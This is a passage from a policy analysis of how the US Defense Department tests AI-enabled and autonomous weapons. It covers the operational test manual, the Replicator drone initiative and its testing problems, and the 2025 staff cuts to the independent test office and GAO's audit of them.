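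Testers must then plan across the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For the drone, the envelope might have four factors (terrain, light, weather and camouflage) with three settings each, which makes 81 combinations. The manual's methods include combinatorial testing, which tests a sample of these combinations to cover interactions between conditions. A well-chosen set of nine flights can include every pair of settings once, such as forest with dusk. But it includes only a third of the three-way combinations, so it could easily miss a fault that occurs only with forest, dusk and camouflage netting together. Each pair also gets only one trial, which is very little evidence about reliability.

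Validated simulation can fill some of the gaps, especially for rare or dangerous conditions. Testers must also plan for conditions that could push the system outside its envelope, such as corrupted data.

The manual requires testers to evaluate the human and the machine together, including when the system leaves its expected range. They also examine the workload, the interface and the instructions. Suppose the drone mistakes ten lorries for armoured vehicles. An alert operator might catch eight of the errors, leaving two lorries at risk, while one who trusts the drone too much might catch only two, leaving eight at risk. A test of the model alone would not reveal this difference, because the model is equally accurate in both cases.

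Testing continues after fielding. Each programme's test strategy must include a monitoring plan and identify the measures that testers must re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. Test organizations must make it possible to detect drift in the incoming data promptly. They also support safeguards such as automatic alerts and rollback to an earlier version of the model. The independent dataset should grow, since a fixed one would gradually stop resembling the battlefield.

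These requirements are stronger than the general phrases of 2021, but they leave a lot to judgement. Tests of the whole system are mandatory, but the manual only lists what tests of the AI model by itself "may include". It sets no minimum number of trials or pass mark, so testers define what counts as enough for each system. The Director must approve any departure from the procedures by programmes on the oversight list. For other programmes, the manual relies on the heads of the services and agencies to follow the procedures.

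The manual also excludes both generative AI (such as language models) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The test office planned to add them once test methods had matured. The exclusion left the Pentagon without a dedicated operational test procedure for two important kinds of AI.

### Guidance for earlier tests

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook gives government test teams advice on developmental testing. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter a model's output. It treats older AI, in which people write the rules, as ordinary software that needs no special methods.

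For systems that learn, the guidebook recommends that testers join at the start and help write testable requirements. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has a certain property. For example, an engineer might prove that the code controlling a drone's weapon never permits firing outside a set area. That proof would not show that the drone recognises vehicles correctly, so physical tests are still needed. Like the manual, the guidebook leaves a full treatment of generative AI and reinforcement learning for later.

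This work survived the change of administration in January 2025, at least for a while. That September, the Department of Defense (2025) issued the companion guidebook on autonomous systems, which lists the 2023 directive and the adoption strategy among the policies relevant to testing.

Testers had also begun to treat speed as a goal of their own. In its report for 2024, DOT&E described investing in automated tools and more agile processes to shorten testing "while maintaining high standards of performance". It also worked with developers of autonomous vessels on test methods that would speed up evaluation. In March 2025, CNAS argued that range safety rules should reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew. Relaxing those rules could allow more flights and so produce more evidence. The rules would be looser only in accepting that the Pentagon might lose more drones.

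### The CDAO's test tools

The commission had wanted common test methods and shared tools, and the CDAO supplied some of both. The CDAO's test strategy frameworks cover four areas: the AI model, its integration into a larger system, the people who use it, and its performance in operations. This is close to the sequence the commission proposed in July 2020.

The tools come from a programme called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. According to the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use*, issued in late 2024, the programme develops publicly available software for testing AI and has also produced a set of test frameworks. With shared software, a tester can compare two companies' vehicle recognisers fairly by adding the same blur or glare to the same images for both. Small programmes also avoid the cost of building their own tools.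 The statement gives no figures for use, so it does not show whether programmes have adopted the tools.

The CDAO also maintains a Responsible AI Toolkit, which guides project teams through the ethical principles and tracks how well their projects meet them. The December 2024 manual refers testers to it. For generative AI, the office had issued guidelines to help the services identify risks and was preparing a separate toolkit. According to the same Department of Defense statement, the office had granted no waivers from the White House's risk management practices for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and did not plan to at the time. This provides a baseline for judging later waivers, although the practices were not rules for testing weapons.

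### Missing guidance

While these documents were appearing, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found weaknesses in how the Pentagon organized its AI work. The nine AI strategies and plans it examined did not fully describe the resources needed or the risks of adopting AI. The Pentagon had not settled which organizations were responsible for what, and its inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. Without a complete inventory, nobody can measure how much of the Pentagon's AI gets tested.

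The Pentagon agreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations, and GAO has since closed six as implemented, though that label can be misleading. One of the six called for a plan for the Joint Common Foundation, the shared development environment that the commission had hoped would include good test tools. The Pentagon first merged key parts of it into another data platform, and by September 2025 had ended support for it altogether. GAO accepted the plan and the replacement systems as meeting the recommendation's intent.

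The seventh recommendation, to define roles and responsibilities, remains open. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, but not the directive that was supposed to follow it. The Pentagon reorganized the office in August 2025 and ordered changes to the charter. In August 2026, officials expected to finish both documents by April 2027, five years after the audit.

A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timetable for writing it. The auditors had asked 13 companies how they bought AI. According to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *Watchdog Says DoD Needs Department-Wide AI Acquisition Guidance*, the companies considered five groups of factors, one of which was testing and evaluating proposed products. Several Pentagon buying resources already mentioned data rights, but a programme office that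 overlooked them could sign a contract that left its testers without access to the training data.

The Pentagon agreed with the audit's four recommendations and planned to issue an instruction on buying AI by September 2024. GAO listed all four as open in status notes from around the end of 2023. The delay was at least partly due to routine bureaucracy. DefenseScoop's *DOD lacks comprehensive guidance for acquiring AI technologies, says GAO* (2023) reported that the Pentagon had paused work on the guidance when it created the CDAO, until the new office had a clearer plan.

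## Replicator, 2023 to 2025

On 28 August 2023, Kathleen Hicks promised to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months under an initiative she called Replicator. The Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them, and would work in several settings, including the air and the sea. Replicator had a public deadline that senior officials would have to answer for, whereas the commission had only recommended a date for an "AI-ready" force.

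Hicks's main reason was China. According to ExecutiveGov (2023), she said in the launch speech that Replicator would help the United States overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", and that the systems would follow the Pentagon's ethical approach to AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), large numbers of cheap drones spread combat power across more targets, and an enemy may have to spend an expensive missile to destroy each one. Officials also told the Service that they were drawing on the war in Ukraine, where Ukrainian forces by some estimates used up to 10,000 cheap systems a month.

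A third motive was to reform the Pentagon. In *Move Fast and Scale*, a history published in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, recall that an adviser first presented the idea to Hicks as a "Trojan Horse" for reform. If senior leaders could deliver one kind of weapon quickly, the rest of the Pentagon might copy the method. Hicks and Sherman still name China's military progress as the source of the urgency, so the race argument strongly influenced the deadline, though it was not the only reason for the programme.

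Before the launch, a small team checked whether the plan was feasible. It looked at whether enough systems were ready "(or enough ready-enough)", where the money would come from, how leaders would oversee the work, and how to present it to the public. Testing was not a separate item. Hicks and Sherman do list testers among the many groups whose separate approvals could slow a programme and who needed a shared sense of urgency. That urgency could help a programme get time on a test range sooner, but it could also give testers a stake in meeting the deadline. Congress had tried to shield testers from that kind of pressure when it created the independent test office.

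### Who ran it and how they chose

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated Replicator but did not take over the services' purchasing. Aditi Kumar, formerly the unit's principal deputy director, described the division of labour at an August 2025 event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). The services led the buying, regional commands worked out how to use the systems, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office led testing and experiments. Each office did its usual job, but faster and in closer contact with the others. Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, chaired a quarterly steering group.

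The services nominated most of the systems. Hicks approved the first group in December 2023 and a second, which put more emphasis on software, the following summer. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, quotes the Pentagon's three criteria for the first group. A system had to meet a commander's need, be technically mature or able to mature in time, and have a route to mass production. The criteria did not require a completed operational test.

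Hicks also skipped the normal procedure for setting requirements, which can take up to two years. The DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find existing requirements that matched the programme's goals. This saved time and, according to the study, carried little risk for commercial products. But testers judge a weapon against its requirements. If officials pick a drone before looking for a matching requirement, they are more likely to choose one that the drone already meets. A test against that requirement may not show whether the drone has what commanders in the Pacific need, such as range.

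In September 2024 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced a second phase, Replicator 2, to protect bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. Its 24-month schedule would begin only after Congress provided the money, which made it less tight than the first phase's. Haley and colleagues still expected the work to be harder, because it involved more installations and organizations. In August 2025 Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, moved the second phase to a new joint task force on counter-drone defence. The task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026.

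### The testing behind the hardware

The Pentagon has named only some of the systems. The table combines the Belfer Center study with remarks by former officials and press reports.

| System | Purpose | Status before Replicator | Trials or use described in accounts of Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | Loitering munition, which circles before diving on a target | Unveiled in 2020; already in Army use | Combat in Ukraine; Army exercises |
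| Ghost-X | Small reconnaissance drone | On sale and cleared for Pentagon use | Army exercises |
| C-100 | Small reconnaissance drone | Cleared for Pentagon use | Army exercises |
| Altius-600 | Loitering munition for the Marines | Armed version announced in 2022 | None described |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Cheaper long-range strike for the Air Force | In development | No full unclassified assessment |
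| Drone boats from several makers | Surface vessels for the Navy | DIU invited new proposals | Navy trials in 2025, with accidents |

Four of the six entries were existing products, which supports the claim that Replicator mostly expanded production of systems that already worked. Kumar recalled that Switchblade production was in single digits when the programme adopted it, while reports from Ukraine were still coming in. Combat provides evidence that no test range can match, but it does not replace a planned test, because nobody controls the conditions or reliably counts the failures.

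Other systems were less mature. On 26 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that technical failures had put Replicator well behind schedule (DroneXL, 2025). According to Responsible Statecraft, the Journal also found that some systems were unfinished or "existed only as a concept" when the Pentagon selected them. The Journal's unnamed sources counted three such systems out of about a dozen. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had warned Congress two years earlier, in *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), that the services might nominate complex technologies they wanted to develop but that were not ready for production.

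Replicator relied heavily on already scheduled events for new testing. In DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’* (2024), Kumar described using scheduled exercises to test the systems "individually and collectively". The command in the Pacific would use the lessons to revise its plans for using the systems. In an exercise, ordinary troops use the equipment, as they do in an operational test. But the main purpose of an exercise is usually to train the unit, so it produces good test data only if testers help plan it and record what happens.

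The results did not always reach the buyers. Haley and colleagues found that reports on field experiments often stayed within one service's chain of command, and that most DIU staff had no login for the joint database of lessons learned. Buyers could therefore order more of a drone without seeing a report of its faults. The researchers had interviewed 29 people in Congress, the Pentagon, industry and universities. One of the researchers had worked for the DIU's deputy director, and they were broadly sympathetic to Replicator, which makes their criticisms of its testing more credible.

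The study also found a shortage of places to test. The Pentagon built most of its ranges for crewed vehicles. Rules on shared airspace limit flights by large groups of drones, and rules on radio interference limit jamming tests. The Navy's test areas are too calm and controlled to resemble a contested sea. Simulators could help, but few can run the software of many different drones, and those are expensive. According to the study, the shortage made it harder to verify that products met contract requirements, and it strained the schedule.

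Range time would have limited testing more than the cost of munitions. The Journal put the price of a Switchblade at around $100,000. Even if testers destroyed a munition in each of the 299 trials needed to show 99% reliability, the weapons would cost about $30 million, or 3% of the roughly $1 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on Replicator's first phase. But at ten trials a day, each system would need 30 days on a range for a single mix of conditions, and a dozen systems would need 360 days if they all had to share one range. That would use up half of the two-year schedule without any tests in rain or under jamming.

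Cheap drones can also justify a lower standard of reliability. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who then commanded the Pacific Fleet, said officials could accept more risk with them because they carry no crew. If one drone in ten falls into the sea, a commander can send a few more. That reasoning does not extend to attacks on the wrong target. If 3,000 armed drones each fly one mission with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making such an attack, the expected number of wrongful attacks is three. Buying drones in large numbers therefore requires more testing for rare, dangerous errors, even though it makes ordinary breakdowns easier to tolerate.

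### The software for groups of drones

Replicator's hardest technical problem was getting drones from different companies to work together. Kumar said she focused on hardware in August 2023 and realized only later that the real challenge was software. The Pentagon hired seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control. T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase until the summer of 2025, said his team spent about six months gathering scattered data, including results from earlier tests, before developers could use it.

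The team then tested combinations of drones and software in stages of increasing complexity. This is sound practice, and it resembles the sequence that the commission had proposed in 2020. According to Kumar, though, the technology becomes much more complex beyond about 30 systems, and the Pentagon had not yet mastered groups larger than that. One reason is the number of possible interactions, since 30 drones form 435 pairs and 300 form 44,850. Testers don't have to examine every pair, but a fault that depends on how two particular drones respond to each other becomes harder to find by sampling. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes autonomous weapons, cited the unpredictability of such groups in a letter to the Pentagon.

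Public reports of trials are mixed. At a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, according to the Journal's sources, drones from different makers sometimes struggled to coordinate once they were out of their operator's sight. At a demonstration in California in August 2025, a drone boat drifted away after its rudder failed, and software on several other boats misidentified objects or failed to identify them. Some participants still considered the demonstration a success.

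Reuters obtained videos of a more serious accident, which happened in July 2025 during a Navy test off California. One drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical care. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers.

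The Belfer Center study had described this weakness in general terms. The DIU preferred to buy software separately from hardware so that it could change suppliers and update the software quickly. But when a system built by two companies fails, each has a reason to blame the other, and the cause is harder to find. After the July accident, the DIU paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended the safety of its product, and the Pentagon did not explain the pause.

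Kumar responded to such reports by saying that the teams were "blowing up some boats" and that this is what testing looks like. She had a point, since a programme that never has a failed trial is probably not testing hard enough. The capsizing is harder to defend, because it put a person in danger. A failed trial is also most useful before the buyer has placed a large order. By August 2025, the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which had made one of the boats in the collision and was building dozens a month.

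### What officials said about Directive 3000.09

According to the Department of Defense text, Hicks approved the revised directive on autonomous weapons seven months before she announced Replicator. Replicator did not change the directive. In February 2024 Kumar said that the DIU was working closely with the Pentagon's policy staff. She said they would "accelerate that review process" and build in the right checks if the directive applied to a system, but she did not mention a waiver.

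Whether a faster review is weaker depends on how officials save the time. Suppose three offices each need four weeks to study a weapon. If they work one after another, the review takes 12 weeks, and if they start together it takes four, with the same amount of scrutiny. Hicks described Replicator's approvals this way, as steps run "in parallel". But officials who must judge test results before fielding cannot begin that part until the tests are over, so they can save further time only by testing faster or accepting less evidence.

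Few of the systems may have needed senior review. Reconnaissance drones carry no weapon, and a loitering munition is exempt if a human operator selects its target. Hicks pointed out that many attritable autonomous systems would have uses other than attack. Whether a system needs senior review matters most for software that lets a group of drones find and strike targets after losing contact with people. *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a 2025 Belfer Center study of Replicator, argued that defending Taiwan would require fully autonomous weapons because an enemy could make communication impossible.

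The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it reviewed any such weapon. In November 2023, a spokeswoman would not say whether any fully autonomous weapon was under formal assessment (Bajak 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Associated Press). By February 2024, officials had still not named one. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Replicator's weapons passed the review quickly, were exempt from it, or had not yet reached it.

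### What had arrived by August 2025

Allen said that by the time he left, Replicator had delivered "hundreds" of drones to troops and had thousands more on contract. He called this "mission accomplished". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) also reported hundreds, citing current and former officials, and the Pentagon declined to give a figure. The target was "multiple thousands", or at least 2,000, so if deliveries were still in the hundreds at the end of August, the programme had reached less than half of it.

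However, Allen's count stops a month or two before the deadline, and production was continuing. The exact total remains secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman maintain that the programme was on track when Hicks left office in January 2025. In 2026 they wrote that they could not tell whether it had met the deadline, and that it might have reached the target since.

Deliveries are also a poor measure of whether the drones work. The best public evidence comes from an Army brigade that had no modern drones before it received Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s. Its commander told Allen's office in May 2025 that the drones had been among the brigade's most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff then spent about an hour going through a "laundry list" of fixes. Typical users had tried the equipment in the field and reported its faults, much as in an operational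 test, but only after delivery.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General independently assessed Replicator in its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative* (2 September 2025). The whole report is classified, and the office has not released a redacted version. The report's full title shows that the inspectors asked whether systems from the first group suited the Indo-Pacific, the theatre they were bought for. The Congressional Research Service had raised the same question, citing the Pacific's long distances and bad weather. It also noted that some members of Congress had found it difficult to get information about the programme.

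One reason for the secrecy was that Hicks and Sherman wanted China to know that the drones were coming but not which ones or how many. Another was that an enemy could learn from test results which kinds of jamming work. But secrecy can also hide a weak test programme, and it leaves the public debate dependent on former officials with a record to defend and on unnamed people with complaints.

### Faster buying or less testing?

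Replicator's defenders can point out that it didn't change the rules for testing. Greenwalt had told Congress that the Pentagon could meet such a timetable only in very limited circumstances, and only by working outside its normal purchasing and budgeting rules. He accused the testing bureaucracy of "gotcha" oversight and wanted naysayers temporarily set aside so that operators could test new equipment in the field. The Pentagon relied heavily on flexible contracts, but it kept the services and the research and engineering office in their usual roles. The directive stayed in force, and the independent test office issued its detailed manual on AI in December 2024, while Replicator was under way.

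Few testing requirements may have applied to these purchases, however. Replicator divided about $1 billion among a dozen or so systems, so most were probably too small to need the testing that the law requires before full production, unless the independent test office designated them for it. Pentagon policy still required realistic testing, but each service largely judged its own tests of these smaller systems. A service could therefore test less to meet a deadline without anyone breaking or changing a rule.

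There is some evidence that this happened. Haley and colleagues warn that faster purchases may rule out extensive safety testing and put the troops who use the equipment at risk. People familiar with the programme told the Journal that the DIU had not rigorously tested platforms and software before acquiring them. The Journal also reported that Navy officers had pushed for BlackSea's boats without clearly understanding their technical limits, and that the boats were not designed for complex long-range missions in the Pacific. If these accounts are accurate, some basic evaluation came too late or did not influence the purchase.

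In a speech in August 2024, Hicks had denied that Replicator would use "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished, which she distinguished from doing paperwork in parallel. She and Sherman nevertheless admire an earlier programme that produced, tested and fielded armoured vehicles simultaneously during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. That programme relied on proven technology, whereas the software meant to steer Replicator's boats together was new.

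The harm from concurrency depends on the fault. Suppose a yard builds 24 boats a month during a six-month Navy trial, for a total of 144. If the trial reveals a software error, engineers can fix it once and copy the correction to every boat, but if the boats lack the range for the Pacific, the Navy owns 144 boats it cannot use as planned. Buying early is therefore easier to defend for software than for hulls, provided someone tests each update.

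The deadline also limited the Army's response to a warning about the Switchblade. According to the Journal, analysis from an Army intelligence centre suggested that the weapon would be vulnerable to jamming. The manufacturer said that it had since improved the design after years of work in Ukraine, but the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because they would have caused delays.

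These reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and some of the people involved blame the services for choosing immature systems. The shortage of test ranges also predates Replicator. Even so, the deadline probably left less time for testing in practice, at least for the drone boats. The race argument was partly responsible, since officials used it to justify the deadline. But nobody can say how much testing the same systems would have received without Replicator, because some might have had more time on the range while others might never have left the laboratory.

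### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator from the DIU, whose director, Doug Beck, had resigned in August, to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under Special Operations Command. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the command's vice commander, took charge of it. According to the Journal's sources, Pentagon leaders hoped the new group would speed up the work and concentrate on the most suitable weapons.

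The group had less than two years to deliver the drones the Pentagon said it needed. The deadline was 2027, the year by which US officials believed China might be ready to seize Taiwan. The race argument thus continued after a change of administration and a missed or nearly missed target, and it led to a second deadline. The group could free test ranges and staff by dropping unsuitable systems. If it kept all of them, it would face the same shortage of ranges with less time.

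The move also left open who would own and maintain the shared software once the drones belonged to separate services, which Kumar had said the Pentagon still needed to decide. The owner would also have to arrange new tests each time a supplier changed the software. In December 2025 Paparo, by then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said Replicator was "very much alive" and that his forces were using it in live exercises "in secure spaces where we can do our maximum learning".

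## Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office, from May 2025

Three months before Replicator's deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the independent test office. His order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), reduced the number of people available to apply the rules for testing weapons but did not change the rules.

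### The order of 27 May 2025

Hegseth told the office to stop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated work done elsewhere. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency". In his view, these functions affected the Pentagon's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He named no rival country and gave no example of a weapon the office had delayed.

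The order capped the office at 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top grade of career officials. All the office's senior executives went on leave immediately, and Hegseth put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, in charge. The Pentagon had seven days to notify civilians who lost their posts and to end the contracts that supplied the office with staff. After 60 days the office could ask for contractors again, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

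Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost roughly $377 million a year, according to the CBS News article *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, so the order implied a cut of about 80%. Salaries could account for only a small part of the savings, since removing 96 posts would save $24 million a year if each cost $250,000. The rest had to come from contracts and other activities the office paid for.

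Contractors did much of the office's technical work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put their number at 100 to 200. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research centre, whose president told employees that the Pentagon had terminated all of IDA's tasks for the office.

### How many people the office lost

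Accounts of the cuts start from different totals. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) used GAO's figure of 126 authorized civilian posts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) added that only 106 of those posts were filled.

| Staff before the cuts | What the number measures | Where it appears |
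|---|---|---|
| 126 | Authorized civilian posts | Defense News, from GAO |
| 118 | Civilian employees | CBS News |
| 106 | Filled civilian posts | Breaking Defense, from GAO |
| About 94 | Total staff | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 89 | Authorized civilian posts in the front office and five subject areas | GAO |

The gap between 126 authorized posts and 106 is due to vacancies. The 89 posts in GAO's table are also authorized posts, but the table has no row for one directorate that the reorganization abolished, which probably explains some of the missing 37. Press reports in 2025 also counted 82 civilians, which would match the total of about 94 if the other dozen were military. It is unclear why the total of about 94 is so far below 106, or where the figure of 118 came from.

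GAO's table is the best guide to the trend because it follows the same areas over time. Those areas had 89 posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The office lost two-thirds of these posts, then recovered to about half its earlier size, or just over a third of all 126 authorized posts. Most or all of the regrowth happened by September 2025, when the office already had 45 posts.

Staffing recovered unevenly. The cyber assessment programme fell from 10 posts to 5 and was back to 9 by January. Space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3, then rose to 9. Land and expeditionary warfare, previously the largest area with 19 posts, fell to 4 and regained only one.

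### GAO's audit

From January to June 2026, GAO reviewed the reorganization at the request of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It compared staffing data from before and after the order, interviewed officials from the test office, the Deputy Secretary's office and the Pentagon's administrative service, and examined IDA's records of the lost contract support.

They concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, who each follow a set of weapon programmes, said they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They reported a particular gap in electronic warfare, which matters for drones because jamming can cut a drone off from its operator or navigation signals. A reviewer who does not understand jamming may approve a test plan with too little of it.

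The workload per post grew even though the office dropped many programmes. By GAO's figures, the office had 265 programmes and 89 posts before the cuts, or about three programmes per post. After the cuts it had 173 programmes and 45 posts, or 3.8 per post. If it had kept all 265 programmes, the ratio would have been 5.9. These ratios leave out military staff and, more importantly, the contractors who had done much of the analysis.

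Staff also lost access for about two months to the Pentagon's central collection of raw test data, which IDA managed. An action officer who takes over a drone programme, for example, needs the earlier results to judge whether a new test plan covers the drone's known weaknesses. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

The loss of senior executives affected the office's influence. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Action officers without supervisory rank took over those roles in addition to their own work. A service can more easily put off a request from a junior official. The Director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy posts into senior supervisory ones.

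Much of this evidence comes from people who had lost colleagues and had reason to stress the harm, but who also knew the workload best. GAO did not list the services' test agencies among the organizations it interviewed, so the audit provides little evidence about whether the services tested less. GAO also did not report a confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault that the office had missed. Action officers warned of a greater risk of "undocumented" shortfalls, which would be hard for an auditor to find within a year.

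### Why the oversight list shrank

The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes in each fiscal year from 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 it fell 35%, from 265 to 173.

GAO found that programmes had left the office's oversight list for several reasons. Some had completed their testing, and the Pentagon had cancelled others. The office had also merged some entries and decided that others no longer needed its oversight. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a review of the whole list against set criteria. A programme could stay if it was, or might become, large enough to count as a major programme, if Congress or Pentagon leaders took a strong interest in it, or if it provided a critical combat capability or a militarily significant change to a weapon.

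The drop of 92 therefore overstates the loss of scrutiny. If the office merges two entries for versions of the same missile, the list gets shorter but the missile gets as much attention as before. The most important cases are those where the office decided to stop watching an active programme, but press accounts of the audit do not give the number of such cases. In August 2026, two members of Congress were still asking the Pentagon how much the staff cuts had contributed to the removals.

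The timing suggests that the cuts contributed to the shortening of the office's list. On 5 August 2025, ten weeks after the order, the Pentagon told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the list had 251 programmes. Two days later the office posted a list without 94 of them, according to a letter that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent to Hegseth that October (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). Losing most of its staff gave the office a reason to shorten the list, even if many of the removals were justified on other grounds.

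The same letter refers to 99 removed programmes. This matches a count by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, which found that programmes under operational test oversight fell from 251 to 152. GAO's total of 173 covers programmes under oversight for operational testing, live-fire testing or both. If the counts are compatible, about 21 programmes stayed on the list only for live-fire testing. For an AI-enabled weapon in that group, the test office would still independently scrutinise whether it destroys its target or survives an attack, but not whether typical troops can use it effectively.

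### Fifteen of about 110 middle-tier efforts

The office oversaw a much smaller share of programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, the faster purchasing route. In fiscal 2024 it received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these programmes. As of February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of the roughly 110 active ones.

This low figure alone does not show the effect of the cuts, because GAO's published findings include no earlier share for comparison. Congress had provided the extra money before the reorganization, and coverage may already have been low. The staff cuts did make it harder to use the money as intended.

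Section 139 does not explicitly mention the middle tier, so a middle-tier programme may go without independent oversight unless the office chooses to include it. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire testing. Pentagon policy still calls for an operational demonstration of middle-tier products. But if a service buys an autonomous drone this way and the drone is not on the office's oversight list, the service can design, run and judge the demonstration without an independent review of the plan. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

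Low coverage here matters especially for AI because the Pentagon had bought Replicator's autonomous systems through fairly small, quick purchases. Systems bought this way may never be added to the list.

### AI programmes and AI test methods

No public breakdown shows how many AI-enabled or autonomous programmes left the list. Most of the removed programmes that Warren and Norcross named are missile-warning systems. They also named the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a crewed aircraft intended to replace some Black Hawk helicopters. The Army was trying to speed up that programme before testing was complete. Any of these systems could contain AI, but their names do not show whether they do.

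The office's report for fiscal 2025 has entries on several uncrewed aircraft, including the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray and the Army's air-launched effects, which are small drones released from other aircraft. These entries do not prove that the aircraft remained under oversight, because the report covers work from the whole year and includes a missile-warning satellite programme that, according to the two members of Congress, had left the list in August.

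The test office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies had sponsored research at Virginia Tech on testing systems that learn and change. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) lists the directorate's acting head among the sponsors, along with the office's chief scientist and its adviser on software and AI. The reorganization abolished the directorate, and what happened to its AI projects is not public.

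The cuts came at a bad time for the office's work on AI. Its AI manual had been in force for less than six months, and it had yet to write procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning. Testers also needed help applying the manual. For example, a small service test team might know how to test a drone's range but need help deciding how many images of snow to use when testing its image-recognition software.

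Some of the work continued. In fiscal 2025 the office completed a report for the Senate on testing whether AI systems can survive attack. A separate Pentagon office, which Hegseth's order did not cover, kept publishing guidance on developmental testing after the cuts.

The independent office acknowledged a shortage of skills, however. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its 2025 report, identifies a need for expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risks of AI-enabled systems. The office also planned to study gaps in expertise across the Pentagon's test workforce, which had already undergone "recent T&E workforce reductions".

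### The Pentagon's defence

In a press release quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon argued that the order would remove redundancy and return the office to its "statutory intent as an oversight body". It also said the change would place more trust in the services and regional commands. This defence has some force, because the services' own test agencies run most operational tests, and Hegseth's order left them in place. The statutory requirements for operational testing before full production also remained.

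Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, partly supported the argument. He thought the office added value but was "burdensome", and that scaling it back might make some sense because its scope had grown over the years. If two sets of experts check the same calculation, removing one may save time without losing much.

William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons buying under President Biden, objected that the services' testers may lack the influence to get faults fixed. The Air Force's test centre, for example, is independent of the office that buys an aircraft, but both belong to the Air Force, which wants the aircraft. LaPlante called the Pentagon's independent office, which can report a weak test directly to Congress, "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

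Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, predicted that its remaining staff would "unquestionably fail at their mission". In fiscal 2025 the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, rejected one strategy, and published 43 reports, which does not support his prediction so far. But that fiscal year began in October 2024 and was about two-thirds over when Hegseth signed the order, so the fiscal 2026 figures will be a better test.

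The quality of the tests that the office reviewed had not clearly fallen either. The office judged 16 of 26 tests fully adequate, a share comparable to that of the previous nine years. It also continued to report unfavorable findings. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, it found four effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. With so few systems, that difference may be due to chance. At the old rate, four or fewer of 11 systems would be found effective about one time in five.

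More worryingly, in 10 of 28 evaluations, early fielding and early operational tests had not produced enough data for a full assessment. The report gives no comparable figure for earlier years, so this may not be a new problem. Even so, it shows that a programme can have an independent evaluation and still lack the evidence needed for a verdict.

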